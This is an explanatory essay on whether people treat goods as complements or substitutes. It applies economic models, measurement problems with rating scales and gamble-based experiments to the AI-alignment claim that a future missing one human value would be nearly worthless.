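# Do People Judge Goods as Complements or Substitutes? The Evidence and Its Bearing on Fragile Values

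## The claim that value is fragile, and how goods can combine

The fragility thesis is the claim that a future shaped by values that lack even one component of human values would be worth almost nothing. It comes from the debate over AI, where people worry about handing the long-run future to a system whose goals match human values closely but not exactly. Whether the thesis is true depends in part on an older question that economists ask about ordinary purchases, which is whether more of one good can make up for less of another. Two goods are complements when having more of one raises the worth of an extra unit of the other, as with left and right shoes, and substitutes when it lowers that worth, as with tea and coffee. If happiness, freedom, knowledge and the other things people care about replace one another easily, a future short of one could still be very good, but if some of them have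 no replacement, losing one might remove nearly all of the future's value.

The thesis takes its name from *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, held that a future whose guiding goals do not inherit human morality in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is boredom. A mind that has almost all human values, but lacks the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. In a second case, a mind pursues the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, and does not care whether any of it really happens. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether such a mind is possible.

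He hedged the claim more than people tend to remember. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he wrote, only more than one of the possible blows. So the thesis is about some goods and perhaps not all. He argued for it only briefly and referred readers to years of earlier posts. The reasoning he sketched from them mostly supports a related claim, that minds in general will not share human values. He thought a typical goal-maximizer would explore for a while and then repeat the best option it had found. How bad the resulting world would be is a separate question, and for that the essay relies on readers' reactions to three imagined cases.

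The boredom case is also complicated, because novelty determines how much the other goods count rather than being a separate good alongside happiness. The replayed future contains a huge amount of happiness, so anyone who judges it worthless must think that the ten-billionth repeat of a happy hour adds nothing.

### Three readings of the thesis

On the reading closest to Yudkowsky's examples, some goods are essential, meaning that if one is missing, no amount of the other goods can make up for it. The future fails if an essential good is missing altogether, though a mild shortage of it may do little harm.

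Goods might instead multiply, so that the worth of a future is the product of the levels of its goods. If any good is at zero, the future is worth nothing, and several middling levels make the product low even when no good is missing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) offer this as a model of how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent world. They suggest that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

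Value can be fragile even where goods add. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss moral views on which the total value is the sum of what each parcel of resources contributes. They argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, much as a few cities hold a large share of a country's people. A civilization that filled the galaxies with merely good things would then achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, even though its goods could all substitute for one another. Part of their evidence is a survey in which people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half put the ratio at two or higher. This is weak evidence, because intensity is not the same as worth and the answers come from memory.

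Studies of how people trade one good against another provide evidence about whether goods are essential and whether their values multiply, but almost none about whether the best uses of resources are rare. The readings also differ on what "almost nothing" means. Yudkowsky's repeated experience is supposed to have no value at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and they say that many futures far below that would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

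### Four formulas

The n goods have levels x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1. V is the worth of the whole.

| Valuation | Formula | Worth when one good is at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | V = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | The sum of the rest |
| Multiplicative | V = x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ | Zero |
| Minimum | V = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Zero |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | V = (w₁x₁^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ | Zero if σ is 1 or below, positive if σ is above 1 |

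Under the additive formula, a unit of one good always makes up for the same shortage of another. More generally, a valuation is additive if each good adds an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so each term may be a curve, such as a square root or a logarithm, instead of a straight line. Under the minimum formula, only the scarcest good matters.

Economists use the CES formula because it contains the other three as special cases. Its one parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ, measures how readily one good replaces another along lines of equal preference. If σ is 2 and freedom becomes 1% more expensive relative to happiness, a person who spends a fixed budget optimally will raise their ratio of happiness to freedom by about 2%. The formula approaches the weighted sum as σ grows without limit, becomes the product when σ is 1, and approaches the minimum as σ falls to 0.

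Whether a good is essential depends on whether σ is above or below 1. When σ is above 1, the exponent ρ is positive, so a good at zero adds nothing to the sum, and the other terms can still grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a good's term grows towards infinity as the good shrinks towards zero. The outer exponent is also negative, so total worth falls towards zero.

Calling goods complements is different from calling them essential, as two small formulas show. Complements are distinguished from substitutes by their interaction, which is the worth of having both goods, plus the worth of having neither, minus the worth of having each alone.

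Two goods can make each other more valuable without either being essential. An example is the CES valuation with σ = 2, V = (√a + √b)², where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. One unit of each gives V = 4, one unit of either alone gives 1, and having neither gives 0. The interaction is positive (4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2), so each good raises the other's value. Neither is essential, because when b is zero, V = a, and four units of a alone are worth as much as one unit of each.

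Suppose V = log a + log b, with logarithms to base 10, and each good can be at a low level of 1 or a high level of 10. V is 2 when both are high, 0 when both are low, and 1 when only one is high, so the interaction is 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0. The valuation is additive, which means the amount of one good doesn't affect how much the other adds. Yet both goods are essential, because V falls without limit as either one approaches zero, whatever the fixed amount of the other. The formula also ranks every combination of a and b the same way as the product a × b, because log a + log b is the logarithm of that product. Over the same levels, the product has a large positive interaction of 100 + 1 − 10 − 10 = 81. The sign of an interaction can therefore change with the scale used to measure value, even when the ranking stays the same.

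The fragility thesis depends on how overall value changes as the amount of one good approaches zero. Whether or not a survey finds a positive interaction between freedom and happiness, that result alone does not show whether either is essential.

### Leaving out one good

How much does it cost to forget a good entirely? Suppose that a fixed budget must cover n goods of equal weight, and that a unit of each costs the same. An optimizer, meaning any agent that pushes the world towards whatever scores highest on its goals, does best by spending an equal share on each. Putting those shares into the CES formula gives a worth proportional to n^(1/(σ−1)). An optimizer that ignores one good spreads the same budget over the other n − 1, and the worth is then proportional to (n − 1)^(1/(σ−1)). The share of value kept is the ratio of the two:

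((n − 1)/n)^(1/(σ−1))

With ten goods and σ = 2, the future keeps 90% of its value, which is a loss but not a catastrophe. At σ = 1.1, the exponent is 10 and the future keeps about 35%. The share falls to 1% when σ is about 1.02, and to zero when σ is 1 or below.

Goods need not have equal weights. If the forgotten good should have received a fraction s of the budget, the share of value kept is (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)). At σ = 1.1, forgetting a good that should have received 1% of the budget leaves 90% of the value, while forgetting one that should have received half leaves 0.1%. So when σ is above 1, the loss depends heavily on how finely one divides up human values and how large the missing piece is. When σ is 1 or below, the size of the piece does not matter if it is lost completely.

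That proviso matters a lot, because an optimizer whose objective leaves out a good may still leave some of it, by accident or because it is useful for something else. The table repeats the ten-good example with none of the forgotten good and with 1% of its ideal amount. In both cases, the optimizer spreads the rest of the budget over the other nine goods.

| Elasticity σ | Share of value kept with none of the forgotten good | Share kept with 1% of its ideal amount |
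|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 1.1 | 35% | 75% |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 0% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% |
| 0 (minimum) | 0% | 1% |

The multiplicative row is surprising because a product with ten equal weights is zero when any one level is zero, but still fairly high when that level is just above zero. This depends on the scale, however. If we drop the weights and multiply the ten levels together, the ranking of futures stays the same, but the share kept falls from 69% to under 3%. Anyone who uses "almost nothing" as a quantity therefore has to explain where the numbers come from. Moorhouse and MacAskill get them from gambles. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

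### A product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill quantify the multiplicative reading with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product halves with each extra factor. The figures they report fit five factors. The mean is about 0.03 (0.5⁵ = 1/32), and three-quarters of futures get less than 0.034 of the maximum. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, so fewer than one in a thousand futures reaches half the maximum.

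If the model averaged the same five draws instead of multiplying them, half of all futures would score above 0.5. The bleak result therefore comes from the rule for combining the factors, which the model assumes. It also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. If a civilization wise enough to get one thing right tends to get the others right, the factors move together. In the extreme case, where all five are always equal, the mean score under multiplication rises to one sixth and about 13% of futures score above 0.5.

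Moorhouse and MacAskill support the rule itself mostly by analogy. Individual wealth follows a pattern that would result if its contributing causes multiplied together. A person whose life is going well in every respect, apart from chronic pain or severe depression, may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate. Wealth is a means to other things, so the comparison need not carry over to what is good in itself. The example of depression is more relevant, but depression also spoils a person's enjoyment of friends, work and food. Because it lowers the other factors directly, adding the factors might produce the same result.

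### What happens to the goods an optimizer ignores

Computer scientists have also studied what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete list of what its designer wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values, and a limit on how much of them can exist at once. A robot receives a goal, the proxy, that mentions only some of the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimizing settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise, the robot could give up some of an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources for something on its list.

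That alone does not make the outcome bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the conditions under which the damage has no limit. For each level of worth, there is a set of states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least that much. If this set is compact for every level, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leaves it, then pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below any given level, as long as an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

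This does not require goods to be complements. In their own example, a system for recommending content, value is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of these four attributes may not add up to more than 100, so the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimizer raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The total falls to about 14. The loss comes from the resource limit, because each further unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. A person may therefore regard goods as perfect substitutes and still lose by neglecting some of them, because one cannot be converted into another at a constant rate.

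In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorems but doubts that they explain why proxies fail. Neth points out that lower limits on attributes can keep the optimization of a proxy from making things worse. Suppose that worth is happiness plus beauty, each with a floor of zero, and that the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty. An optimizer that cares only about happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a gain from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, though the best possible total was about 6.6. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any valuation with a worst possible level, when surely a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

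He replaces it with two milder conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of some unmentioned attribute, and it guarantees that the proxy misses the optimum. Actual Balance holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. In that case, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves the world worse than it began. Researchers could ask people about Actual Balance one good at a time, for example whether a world with no beauty but as much happiness as possible would be worse than the present one. A yes would fall well short of the fragility thesis, because a future can be worse than 2026 and still be worth a great deal.

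Neth distinguishes proxies that leave out an attribute from proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assumed that training had made an agent care about every attribute humans care about, always preferring more to less, and left open only the rates at which it trades one attribute against another. They considered the states where no attribute can be increased without reducing another, and proved that if humans regard even one of these states as bad, some agent of this kind will steer the world to it. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off rate, it serves as many meals as the budget allows and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

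The result fits the ten-good example. An optimizer that values all ten goods, but treats them as perfect substitutes and gives one a slightly higher weight, will spend its entire budget on that one. If human values have a σ of 2, this preserves 10% of the value, compared with 90% when the optimizer only leaves out one good. At σ = 1.1, it preserves one ten-billionth. A mistake about how goods combine can therefore lose far more value than leaving a good off the list.

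Cross and colleagues prove only that ruinous proxies exist. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. A total loss, down to the worst possible state, also requires the set of feasible states to have an unusual shape.

### Grace's and Carlsmith's doubts

Katja Grace, who studies the prospects of AI, has questioned whether slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless outcome. She observed that the standard examples all involve someone who writes down a list of values and leaves one out, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine that learns what faces look like from many pictures makes small mistakes of a different kind, and most of its faces look very much like faces. She guessed that learned values would be wrong in similarly minor ways that preserve most of the worth. She also noted that the argument assumes a system that takes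 over quickly and keeps its first set of values for good, with no chance for anyone to correct it.

Arithmetic supports her distinction. If a proxy never differs from the true worth of any possible state by more than ε, then the state that maximizes the proxy is worth at most 2ε less than the best state. Disaster therefore requires a proxy that is badly wrong about states the optimizer will reach. Omitting an essential good produces such a proxy, because the error is greatest where that good runs out, and optimization pushes toward those states. Whether a machine's learned values have such gaps is a separate question from whether a gap would be ruinous. The second depends on human values, and Grace's point does not answer it.

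The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure than Yudkowsky about when the thesis holds. He restates it as the claim that if any two agents' values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimizes intensely will be poor by the other's standards. This fails for some pairs of agents. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be happy with the future of someone who wants as many as possible, and people who care mainly about preventing suffering may be content with a universe of paperclips or bare rock. Carlsmith adds that paperclips are a loaded example, because they are nowhere near human values and the thesis is supposed to concern small differences. He thinks that, as they stand, neither the imagined cases nor the general argument from extreme optimization is enough to show where the thesis applies.

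He also thinks that it can become false quite easily if the agent in charge has some direct concern for how things go by other people's standards. How much concern is enough again depends on how goods combine. In the ten-good example, an agent that ensured only a hundredth of the ideal amount of a good it did not care about would preserve 92% of the value at σ = 2, but 1% under the minimum formula.

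## What a test must do to tell complements from substitutes

Finding out how people combine two goods takes at least four judgments. A researcher describes a world in which happiness and freedom are both at a high level, one in which only happiness is high, one in which only freedom is high, and one in which both are low. Psychologists call this a two-by-two design. Suppose that one person gives these ratings out of 10:

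| | High freedom | Low freedom |
|---|---|---|
| High happiness | 9 | 6 |
| Low happiness | 6 | 1 |

Suppose a person rates a world with both happiness and freedom 9, a world with only one of them 6, and a world with neither 1. The interaction is the rating for both plus the rating for neither, minus the ratings for each alone, or 9 + 1 − 6 − 6 = −2. Freedom adds five points to an unhappy world but only three to a happy one, so the goods look like substitutes. That conclusion assumes a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and nobody told the person to use it that way. The ratings reliably give only an order. Squaring them keeps that order, but freedom now adds 35 to an unhappy world and 45 to a happy one. The interaction becomes 81 + 1 − 36 − 36 = +10, and the goods look like complements.

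### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they studied memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people forget faster under one condition than under another, as measured by their chance of answering correctly. Theorists care about the quality of the information in memory, but usually nobody knows how quality translates into a chance of answering correctly. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two, all of them always rising. The difference in the rate of forgetting also holds for quality with two of the curves, disappears with the third, and reverses with the fourth. He concluded that researchers who know only that the curve rises can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of two conditions depends on the other variable.

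For freedom and happiness, a crossover would mean that freedom improves a happy world and makes an unhappy one worse, or the reverse. No rescaling can remove a crossover without changing the order of two worlds. But most people presumably think that each good improves a world whatever else it contains. Their ratings would never cross over, so some rescaling could always turn a negative interaction into a positive one. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue more generally that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. In the example, the interaction is the smallest effect, at two points, while the effect of each good adds up to eight (three in one row or column and five in the other).

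An intermediate case matters a lot for fragile values. If a world without freedom or without happiness is worthless, the four ratings might be 9, 0, 0 and 0. Any rescaling leaves three equal numbers below a higher one, so the interaction is positive on every scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such patterns "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on an exact tie. A statistical test that finds no difference between two conditions does not show that they are equal, and small differences are especially hard to detect at the end of a scale. A respondent who rates a world without freedom 0 cannot give a lower rating to a world with neither good, even if they think it is worse.

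Researchers often overlook that rescaling can remove an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove by rescaling. When they showed 100 students and academics, mostly psychologists, a graph of a removable interaction along with a conclusion about memory, only four recognized the problem.

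Happiness surveys raise the same difficulty, because they record answers in ordered categories such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible. Those results compare the average happiness of two groups. Testing for an interaction requires even stronger assumptions about the scale, because an interaction is a difference between differences.

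How people use such scales is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken neighbouring answers to be. On an index where 0 means even spacing and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale, the 883 people who passed the checks averaged about 0.17. Randomly placed sliders would average about 0.3. Kaiser and Lepinteur call the unevenness mild. They also reproduced 73 published papers on wellbeing and found that a plausible transformation of the scale could reverse the sign of about a quarter of the results. If any transformation that keeps the order is allowed, the share rises to about 60%.

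Mild unevenness in the scale is enough to remove the example's interaction of −2. It vanishes if each step between 6 and 9 is really worth about 1.3 points and each step between 1 and 6 about 0.8, a spacing that scores less than 0.08 on the index. Squaring the whole scale scores about 0.19, which is roughly as uneven as the average respondent's usage. Removing a larger interaction would take more unevenness. Ratings of 9, 8, 8 and 1 have an interaction of −6, and the mildest rescaling that removes it scores about 0.30. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that uneven use of the scale varied from person to person in largely unsystematic ways, so some of it may cancel out in averages over many people. Ratings can therefore be useful when the interaction is large, but a small interaction is weak evidence of whether goods are complements or substitutes.

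### Choosing between gambles

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people to choose between two coin-flip gambles instead of giving ratings. The all-or-nothing gamble gives both happiness and freedom on heads and neither on tails. The one-good gamble gives only happiness on heads and only freedom on tails. Each good has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the only difference is whether the goods come together.

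If people choose by expected worth, the comparison is between these two amounts:

All-or-nothing gamble: ½ V(both) + ½ V(neither)

One-good gamble: ½ V(happiness only) + ½ V(freedom only)

The first line minus the second is half the interaction, so people prefer the all-or-nothing gamble if the goods are complements and the one-good gamble if they are substitutes.

The all-or-nothing gamble gives an even chance of both goods or neither, and the one-good gamble gives an even chance of happiness alone or freedom alone. If a world with neither good is worth 1, and happiness adds 4 and freedom 5 regardless of the other, then the worlds with both goods, happiness alone, freedom alone and neither are worth 10, 5, 6 and 1. Both gambles have an expected worth of 5.5, and the person is indifferent. If the values of the two goods multiply, with low levels of 2 and high levels of 10, a world is worth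 100 with both goods, 20 with either alone and 4 with neither, so the all-or-nothing gamble has the higher expected worth, 52 against 20. If either good alone makes a world worth 9, having both adds nothing, and having neither leaves 1, the one-good gamble has the higher expected worth, 9 against 5. Economists call a preference for the one-good gamble correlation aversion.

The additive prediction also holds for more complicated gambles. Drawing on a result by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, Engel and Wellman (2010) explain in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* that worth adds up across goods when preferences over gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each good, not on which levels occur together.

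Squaring the worths is no longer a problem, because it changes which gamble people choose. The one-good gamble is better, by 6 to 5, if the true worths are 9, 6, 6 and 1, but the all-or-nothing gamble is better, by 41 to 36, if the true worths are the squares of those numbers. So two people can rank the four worlds identically and still choose different gambles. The choices fix the worths except for the position of zero and the size of the unit, and changing either of those cannot flip the sign of an interaction.

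Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, put the three cases into one formula. Let u₁ and u₂ measure the two goods, from 0 at the low level to 1 at the high level, and let U be the worth of a combination, from 0 when both are low to 1 when both are high. Then

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k · k₁k₂ · u₁u₂

Here k₁ and k₂ are the values of having each good alone. A researcher finds k₁ by asking what chance of getting both goods rather than neither would be as attractive as having the first good alone for certain. Because U is 1 when both goods are high, the constant k must equal (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). The numerator is the interaction, so k is positive for complements, zero for an additive valuation and negative for substitutes. Taken at face value, the ratings 9, 6, 6 and 1 give k₁ = k₂ = 0.625 and k = −0.64, but squaring the ratings first gives k = 0.65.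 The lowest possible k is −1, when one good alone is as valuable as both, and k grows without limit as the value of each good alone falls to zero.

The formula holds only if a person's choices among gambles over one good do not depend on the level of the other. It does not fit someone who would take big risks for happiness in a free society but none in an unfree one.

### Gambles and the value of futures

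Gambles suit the fragility thesis particularly well because Moorhouse and MacAskill already use them to measure the value of futures. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so a future worth 0.01 is as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction. The claim that a future is worth almost nothing can therefore be tested by offering people a gamble. If a happy future without freedom is worth less than 0.01, it is better to give it up for that 1% gamble. Many people who would call the unfree future a tragedy would probably refuse.

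The definition also determines which version of the product to use in the ten-good example, where a future with 1% of one good kept either 69% or under 3% of the value. The 69% figure is right for someone who would trade that future for a gamble between the ideal future and extinction only if the chance of the ideal future were above 69%, and the lower figure is right for someone who would accept a 3% chance.

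Defining value in this way has drawbacks. Moorhouse and MacAskill have to assume that a moral view can compare any two prospects and that its preferences among gambles are consistent, and they grant that some reasonable views don't meet these assumptions. They also draw the uncomfortable conclusion that, if near-best futures are as hard to reach as they believe, many futures that seem wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction.

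Choices between gambles also depend on both how goods combine and how a person feels about risk. Suppose the four worlds are worth 10, 5, 5 and 0, so their values are additive, but someone treats the worse result of a coin toss as though it had a 60% chance. They will value the all-or-nothing gamble at 4 and the one-good gamble at 5, and will seem to regard the goods as substitutes. Caution pushes people towards the one-good gamble, so choosing the all-or-nothing gamble is more informative.

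Engel and Wellman describe a scale that doesn't use gambles. People compare the strengths of their preferences, for example by judging whether moving from one world to another is a bigger gain than moving from a third to a fourth. In an auction, the extra money a buyer would pay measures this strength. The researcher could ask whether gaining freedom would improve a happy life more than an unhappy one. Someone might answer that it would improve both equally and still avoid the all-or-nothing gamble out of caution. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, that caution is part of how much futures are worth. People who think worth is separate from attitudes to risk will see the caution as a distortion, and no survey can resolve that disagreement.

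### Offering more of the other good

The sign of an interaction does not show whether a good is essential, so researchers need a separate test for that, the compensation test. It starts from a world with modest amounts of happiness and freedom. The researcher offers to replace it with a world that has no freedom but more happiness, and keeps raising the happiness for as long as the person refuses. Freedom is essential to the person if they would refuse any amount of happiness, and not essential if they accept at some point. Rescaling worth does not affect the answer, because the person chooses only between outcomes that are certain.

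The next table shows that the gamble test and the compensation test are independent by giving one formula for each combination of answers. In the formulas, a and b are the amounts of the two goods. Each gamble involves a low level of 1 and a high level of 10.

| Choice between gambles | Enough of one good makes up for none of the other | No amount makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing gamble (complements) | (√a + √b)² | a × b |
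| Indifferent (additive) | a + b | log a + log b |
| One-good gamble (substitutes) | √(a + b) | −1/(a × b) |

The three formulas on the right all rank riskless outcomes the same way, with a higher a × b always better. Someone whose values follow −1/(a × b) will choose the one-good gamble every time, but still won't give up the last of their freedom for any amount of happiness. So evidence of correlation aversion does not refute the fragility thesis.

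An acceptance is much stronger evidence than a refusal, because no researcher can offer unlimited happiness. A person who refuses ten times as much might accept a thousand times as much, or might have trouble imagining the difference. A person might also refuse because of the world they start from. Suppose that freedom can contribute at most 6 units of worth and happiness at most 5, and that the two simply add. Someone who starts with the full amount of both, worth 11, should refuse to give up freedom for any amount of happiness, because a world without freedom is worth at most 5. That is a serious loss, but 5 is far from "almost nothing". The researcher should therefore repeat the test from a poorer starting world. If someone prefers even tiny amounts of both goods to a vast amount of happiness without freedom, a ceiling on what happiness can contribute doesn't explain the refusal.

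A "low" level of a good can't stand in for its absence in any of these tests. Suppose a world with levels a and b of two goods is worth a × b/10, and a survey compares levels of 8 and 10. The four possible worlds are worth 10, 8, 8 and 6.4. A respondent who answers in whole numbers will give 10, 8, 8 and 6, which is exactly additive. If the low level is 0, the same valuation gives 10, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplication and addition are hard to tell apart between 8 and 10, so the first set of ratings gives no sign that worth falls to 0 when either good is absent. Verbal descriptions can also mislead, because a reader who learns that a society has "little freedom" may picture an ordinary country with strict laws, where people still choose their friends and what they eat. A survey about the absence of a good has to describe that absence in a way respondents believe.

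### Averaging

All of this assumes that people judge a whole by how much good it contains. The psychologist Norman Anderson argued that they often take a weighted average of their judgments of its parts instead, a rule he tested on impressions of people described by lists of adjectives. If they do, adding a mildly good part to a very good whole can lower their judgment of the whole.

Averaging can produce a zero, positive or negative interaction in a two-by-two design. Suppose a high level of a good scores 10 and a low level scores 2. With equal weights, the four worlds score 10, 6, 6 and 2, and the interaction is zero. If a low part counts three times as heavily as a high one, perhaps because bad news stands out, each mixed world scores (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4 and the interaction is +4, as with complements. If the high part counts three times as heavily, each mixed world scores 8 and the interaction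 is −4, as with substitutes. None of these results would show that one good changes the worth of the other.

To detect averaging, a researcher has to vary whether a description mentions a good at all. Suppose people rate a life 9 when told only that it is very happy, and 1 when told only that it is unhappy. If they average with equal weights, mentioning that the life also contains a modest amount of knowledge, which scores 5, lowers the first rating to 7 and raises the second to 3. No rescaling can remove this crossover interaction, so it is interpretable by Loftus's standard. But it is more likely to arise because people use the mean as a shortcut when they rate descriptions than because knowledge makes happy lives worse.

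A person who averages the scores of two goods can also appear to treat one of them as essential. If happiness scores at most 10 and a complete lack of freedom scores 0, a world without freedom never averages above 5 under equal weights. The person will therefore refuse to trade a world where both goods score 6 for any world without freedom, however happy. A test can distinguish this person from someone for whom freedom is essential by starting from a worse world. If both goods score only 2, the person who averages will accept a very happy world without freedom, while the person for whom freedom is essential will still refuse.

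## Gambles over two goods, and the valuation of health

Economists defined correlation aversion decades before they had much data on it. Bruno de Finetti described the preference in 1952, Scott Richard described it again in 1975 as a form of risk aversion over several goods, and Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny refined the definition in 1980. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2007), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, then made it easy to test by matching it to a choice about two losses, one of health and one of money. A correlation-averse person would rather suffer exactly one of them for certain than toss a coin between suffering both and suffering neither. Such a person will also save more if they expect their health to decline, because money will matter more to them when they are ill.

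### Petrol, beef and money at two dates

In 1980 the decision theorist Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people gambles over petrol and minced beef. One gamble gave an even chance of 16 gallons of petrol and ten pounds of beef, or nothing. The other gave an even chance of the petrol alone or the beef alone. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) report in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* that all but two people were clearly averse to the all-or-nothing gamble, and they know of no earlier test with real rewards. The data had problems, since answers shifted with the way he asked the question, and some people preferred less of a good to more.

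Petrol doesn't affect how beef tastes, so the goods themselves give little reason to expect a strong interaction. But each prize saves the winner some money. Anyone who thinks of the prizes as dollars is choosing between a moderate sum for certain and a coin toss between double that sum and nothing, and ordinary caution about money is enough to explain a preference for the certain sum. Von Winterfeldt found that aversion to the all-or-nothing gamble seemed unrelated to caution about a single good, but the sample of 18 people was too small to settle the question.

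Andersen and colleagues studied payments to a representative sample of Danish adults at two dates, between two weeks and a year apart. In a typical choice, option A paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other, with a 10% chance that the large amount came first. Option B had a 10% chance of paying the large amount at both dates and a 90% chance of paying the small amount at both. The next choice raised both 10% chances to 20%, and so on up to 100%, when B was certain to pay the large amount at both dates. Everyone should therefore choose B by the end. If money were worth the same at either date, someone who valued each payment independently of the other would switch to B when the chance passed 50%. Someone who switched only at 70% would be correlation averse.

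Each person made 40 such choices. Other tasks measured their caution about a single payment and their impatience, since both also affect the switching point. Andersen and colleagues then fitted the formula

V = (D₁u(x₁) + D₂u(x₂))^(1−η) / (1−η), where u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the payments, D₁ and D₂ discount them for delay, r measures caution about a single payment, and η measures correlation aversion. The formula is additive when η is 0. Andersen and colleagues found that people were correlation averse and rejected the additive formula.

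In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between the two dates, σ, is 1/r, whatever the value of η. Andersen and colleagues estimate r to be below 1, so σ is above 1 and neither payment is essential, even though people were correlation averse.

A newer experiment, Rohde and Yu's *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2022), did not rely on a formula of this kind. It measured attitudes separately for payments that tend to be high or low together and payments that tend to offset each other, because the two attitudes can differ when people do not choose by expected worth. It found correlation aversion on average in both cases.

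These results have limited relevance to fragile values, because money in March and money in June are the same good. Someone who can save and borrow freely cares only about the total. Andersen and colleagues had to assume that their participants couldn't undo the gambles by saving or borrowing. The one-good gamble pays the same total either way, so if people think in totals, ordinary caution about money again predicts that they will choose it. Money is close to the best case for substitution, whereas happiness and freedom have no common unit in which to add them up.

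### Money and years of life

Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, used two goods that differ more, money and years of life. They asked 98 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who took part for course credit, to imagine having €240,000 and 40 years left to live. Some gambles offered gains of up to €44,000 or nine years, and others involved losses of up to €30,000 or five years. To measure caution about each good alone, they also asked people to choose between getting exactly one of two changes in the same good and risking both or neither.

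| Choice | Share choosing the cautious option, gains | Share choosing the cautious option, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Money alone | 81% | 48% |
| Years alone | 88% | 47% |
| Money and years (one-good gamble) | 77% | 32% |

People acted as though money and years were substitutes for gains and complements for losses. Of the 98 participants, 53 showed both patterns. Participants were more consistent with gains than with losses. Across repeated questions, they gave the same answer 77% of the time, which is normal for such experiments.

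A single valuation of money and years could produce the reversal if the interaction were negative above €240,000 and 40 years and positive below. But Attema and colleagues chose that starting point, and it would be a strange coincidence if the interaction changed sign exactly there, so the framing of the outcomes in the questions is a better explanation.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, cannot explain the reversal alone. Researchers have documented it for health as well as money, as Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018) note in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*. But if every loss counts double, the losses still add, and a person is still indifferent between the two gambles. Diminishing sensitivity would explain the reversal. If a second gain adds less than the first, people want to be sure of one gain, and if a second loss hurts less than the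 first, they will risk both losses for a chance of none.

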